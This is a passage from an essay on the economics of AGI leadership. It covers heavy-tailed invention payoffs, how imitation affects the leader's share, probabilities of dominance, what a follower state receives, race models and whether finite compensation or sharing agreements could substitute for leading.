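However, Scherer and colleagues found that a lognormal distribution usually fitted the whole sample better than a power law. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the payoff follows a bell curve. This happens when a value goes through many random percentage changes, as a share price does. Lognormal payoffs can be extremely unequal, but their average is always finite.

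Silverberg and Verspagen (2007), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, looked more closely at the largest values, using patent owners' own valuations from the Netherlands and Britain, Harvard's licence income, and patent citation counts. They agreed that the overall distribution resembles a lognormal, but argued that its tail is fatter. They estimated a tail index of about 3 to 5 for citations and 0.6 to 1 for financial returns, so the average financial return may not be finite. By contrast, Harhoff, Vopel and Scherer (1997), in *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions*, had found that a lognormal fitted even the tail best for German patents.

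The disagreement is hard to settle because it concerns the few largest cases. The estimate for newly listed companies uses only 13 such cases. Scherer and colleagues' initial search for these companies missed Microsoft. Investing $1,000 in each of the 110 companies they found would have produced $534,580 by the end of 1995, only 7% more than the same investment in a NASDAQ index. A further $1,000 in Microsoft would have become $129,958, raising the total by almost a quarter and the advantage over the index to 31%.

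These data are only a loose guide to AGI because they describe differences among many inventions, whereas AGI is a single development of unknown size. Most of them also record only what the owners earned, excluding the value that went to users and imitators. A very large return could therefore reflect either an unusually valuable invention or an owner who kept an unusually large share of its value.

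### The size of the gain

The leader's payoff from AGI is the total gain multiplied by the share the leader captures, which cannot exceed one. Increasing that share from 2% to 90% would multiply the payoff by only a finite factor, 45. If the leader's payoff has an infinite average, the total gain must have one too.

There are no data on the total gain from AGI, but uncertainty about growth can easily produce a power law. Suppose a forecaster expects AGI to add an average of 5 percentage points a year to economic growth, and considers each further 5 points about 2.7 times less likely (an exponential distribution). If the extra growth is g, income after T years is e^(gT) times what it would otherwise have been. That multiple has a power-law tail with an index of 1/(0.05·T), which is 2 after ten years, 1 after 20 and 0.67 after 30.

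This forecaster puts the chance of extra growth above 20 percentage points a year at only about 2%, yet the expected multiple of income 20 years ahead is infinite. If the forecaster used a normal distribution for growth instead, the multiple would be lognormal and its expected value finite. The two forecasts differ mainly in the probability of growth rates that no country has ever sustained.

Many economists expect bottlenecks to keep the gain much smaller. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model production as a set of tasks in which the slowly improving ones, called weak links, hold back the rest. In a simple version of such a model, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, an unlimited supply of 2% of the economy's tasks raises output by only about 2%, while an unlimited supply of 90% raises it tenfold. The gain is therefore limited unless machines can do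 practically everything. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, accordingly argues that growth will accelerate only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI developers to these bottlenecks. Coey cites Jones and Tonetti's estimate that output will be 4% higher by 2040. Their model is based on past automation, which replaced tasks a few at a time, so it may fit AGI poorly. If they are right, though, the total gain is too small for even a dominant leader to earn an astronomical payoff from it.

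### How imitation changes the tail

If the total gain has a power-law tail and the leader's share is independent of the gain, the leader's payoff has a power-law tail with the same index, even though imitation takes most of the gain away. This follows from Breiman's lemma, which *Simple models for multivariate regular variations and the Hüsler-Reiss Pareto distribution* (Ho and Dombry, 2017) sets out. Multiplying the gain by an independent share makes all enormous payoffs rarer by the same factor.

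If the tail index is 1 and leaders always keep 2% of the total gain, close to Nordhaus's estimate of 2.2%, a payoff above a trillion dollars is 50 times rarer than a total gain above a trillion dollars. The same ratio holds at a quadrillion. With an index of 1, the average gain is infinite, and so is 2% of it, so a low captured share does not by itself show that the payoff to leading is limited.

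Share and gain may not be independent. Cui and Wang (2024) show in *A Breiman's theorem for conditional dependent random vector* that the index also stays the same under some kinds of dependence. Roughly, the result holds if knowing the share changes the probability of an enormous gain only by a factor that doesn't depend on how large the gain is.

The tail of the leader's payoff becomes thinner if the leader's share keeps falling as the gain grows. Suppose the share drops by 37% with every tenfold increase in the gain. If the gain has a tail index of 0.9, the leader's payoff then has an index of 1.125, which makes its average finite instead of infinite. Some fall of this kind is plausible, because Kenneth Arrow's argument about large inventions implies it, rivals try harder to copy something more valuable, and governments would probably tax or regulate an enormous profit more heavily than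 an ordinary one.

Self-improving AI could have the opposite effect. If AI speeds up its own research, the same process might produce both a huge gain and a huge lead, so the leader's share would be largest when the gain was largest. The payoff's tail index still couldn't fall below the gain's, because the share can't exceed one, but enormous payoffs would be far more common than one would estimate from the leader's average share. The link between gain and lead is uncertain, since in Burtsev's model of two laboratories, progress can explode while the lead shrinks.

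### Three outcomes with invented numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how much the leader's expected share of the gain depends on its chance of dominating. The leader keeps 2% of the gain if its lead erodes, 15% if it has lasting market power, and 90% if it dominates. A sceptic and a believer disagree only about how likely each outcome is.

| Outcome | Leader keeps | Sceptic's probability | Adds to expected share | Believer's probability | Adds to expected share |
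|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lead erodes | 2% | 80% | 1.6 points | 72% | 1.4 points |
| Market power lasts | 15% | 18% | 2.7 points | 18% | 2.7 points |
| The leader dominates | 90% | 2% | 1.8 points | 10% | 9.0 points |
| All outcomes | | 100% | 6.1% | 100% | 13.1% |

The sceptic expects the leader to keep 6.1% of the gain, with about 30% of that coming from dominance. The believer expects 13.1%, with about 68% coming from dominance. Moving eight percentage points of probability from erosion to dominance more than doubles the expected value of leading.

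Disagreements about ordinary competition matter less. If the sceptic decided that a leader with lasting market power would keep 25% instead of 15%, the expected share would rise by 1.8 points. Doubling what the leader keeps under erosion would add 1.6 points. The dispute is therefore mainly about the probability of dominance. If the chance of lasting market power stays at 18%, dominance accounts for more than half of the expected share once its probability exceeds about 4.7%.

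The example assumes the gain is equally large in all three cases. If dominance came with a gain ten times as large, dominance would account for about 81% of the leader's expected payoff, even at the sceptic's 2% probability. So someone who thinks dominance is unlikely also has to consider how large the gain would be if it happened.

It is hard to tell from history whether the chance of lasting dominance is 2% or 10%. Suppose 20 earlier general-purpose technologies had each failed to give anyone lasting dominance. The chance of that record is 67% if the true probability is 2% per technology, and 12% if it is 10%. The record would favour the sceptic's 2% by more than five to one, but only if AGI resembles the earlier technologies, which the believer denies. RAND's 100-fold income gaps don't supply the probability either, because their frequency depends heavily on the ranges RAND chose.

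### What a follower receives

The table leaves out what a state would receive as a follower, which varies even more between the three cases.

If two countries each account for a fifth of the world's AI use and the leader's advantage erodes, users and imitators receive 98% of the gain, so each country gets 19.6% of the total. The leading country also gets the remaining 2% as rent, so it gains about a tenth more than the follower. The follower must still be able to adopt the technology well, but it can do so cheaply and without anyone's permission.

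If market power lasts, users and imitators receive 85% of the gain. The follower gets 17% and the leader 32%, almost twice as much. The follower still benefits, because no buyer has to pay more for AI than it is worth to them. But the follower is more exposed, because a supplier without close competitors can raise prices or refuse to sell.

If the leader dominates, the follower gets whatever the leader allows, which could still be a lot. If AGI multiplied world output by 100 and the leader kept 90% of the gain, the remaining 10% would be almost ten times today's output. But a leader able to dominate militarily could also seize what the follower already has or dictate its laws, which would leave the follower worse off than if nobody had built AGI.

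Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race between two players who choose when to deploy AGI. The winner takes everything, and the loser gets about nothing and gives up its sovereignty. AGI might also cause a catastrophe that hurts both equally, whoever deploys it, so this risk cancels out when a player compares going first with going second. Tan finds a "suicide region" in which both would rationally rush to deploy despite expecting a net loss. A worse catastrophe makes this region larger.

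The model is useful for showing what follows if dominance is certain, but its conclusions depend mostly on that assumption. A state that expected leads to erode would lose little by letting a rival go first, so it would have much less reason to rush. In a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their model covers the choice to start a race, while his covers a race already under way. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) goes further, arguing that racing increases so many risks that it is not even in the likely winner's interest.

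### Whether finite compensation could be enough

If a state valued money in direct proportion to its amount, and the payoff to leading in AGI had an infinite average, no fixed sum would be worth as much to the state as leading. The same reasoning implausibly implies that the state should give up everything it owns for a one-in-a-million chance of leading, because the average payoff to that chance would also be infinite.

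Chen and Wang describe a similar problem, the St. Petersburg paradox, in which the prize in a coin game starts at $2 and doubles with each toss until the coin lands tails. The average prize is infinite, yet few people would pay more than $20 to play. Their caution is close to right for any real casino, because its funds are finite. If the casino could pay out no more than about $1 billion, the average prize would be about $31.

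People also value extra money less as they become richer. Economists often model this with the logarithm of wealth, so each doubling is worth the same. By that measure, a power-law payoff with a minimum of 1 and an index of 0.7 is worth about as much as a guaranteed 4.2, even though its average is infinite.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones shows how much depends on the choice of utility function. With logarithmic utility, the gains from AI could justify a one-in-three chance of human extinction. If the value of extra consumption falls somewhat faster, total utility has an upper limit, and even infinite consumption is worth only a small risk. In the mildest of the bounded cases he highlights, doubling a country's income provides half the benefit of infinite income, while falling to a tenth of its present income does nine times as much harm as infinite income would do good.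 A country with these preferences should worry far more about being coerced than about missing out on enormous gains.

A state may care more about its share of world power than about money. Its payoff would then be bounded, because no share can exceed 100%. But the state would also be harder to compensate, because a rival's gain in power is a loss for the state, and extra income does not make up for it.

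When the stakes are financial, an agreement can offer a percentage of the gain instead of a fixed sum. The payment then has the same tail index as the gain, so it grows in the cases that a fixed sum would fail to cover. With the invented numbers, 6.1% of the gain would match the rent the sceptic expects from guaranteed leadership, and 13.1% would match what the believer expects. A state with an even chance of leading would need about half as much, though it would also want protection against the harm it might suffer as a follower.

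Two rivals can both gain by agreeing in advance to share what the winner gets. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which the United States and China each have an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources or with 1. With logarithmic utility, that gamble is worth the same to each as a guaranteed 100 units, but sharing would give each 5,000. An even split remains attractive to both until one side's chance of winning exceeds about 92%, when that side has little reason to agree.

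The compensation's weak point is enforcement, because a country that achieves dominance can stop paying. That outcome accounts for most of what the believer thinks the state gave up. To average the same 13.1% from the other two outcomes alone, the state would have to receive 14.6% of the gain in each. If the lead eroded, the leader would have earned only 2%, so most of the money would have to come from taxes on users.

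Forethought suggests that rivals could instead grow at the same pace, watching each other closely enough to retaliate against small violations before either gets too far ahead. This works only if no single violation is decisive, which might not hold during a very fast intelligence explosion. A state worried about being dominated would therefore want part of its compensation in advance and in a form it controls, such as computing power on its own territory or a deterrent that the leader can't disable.
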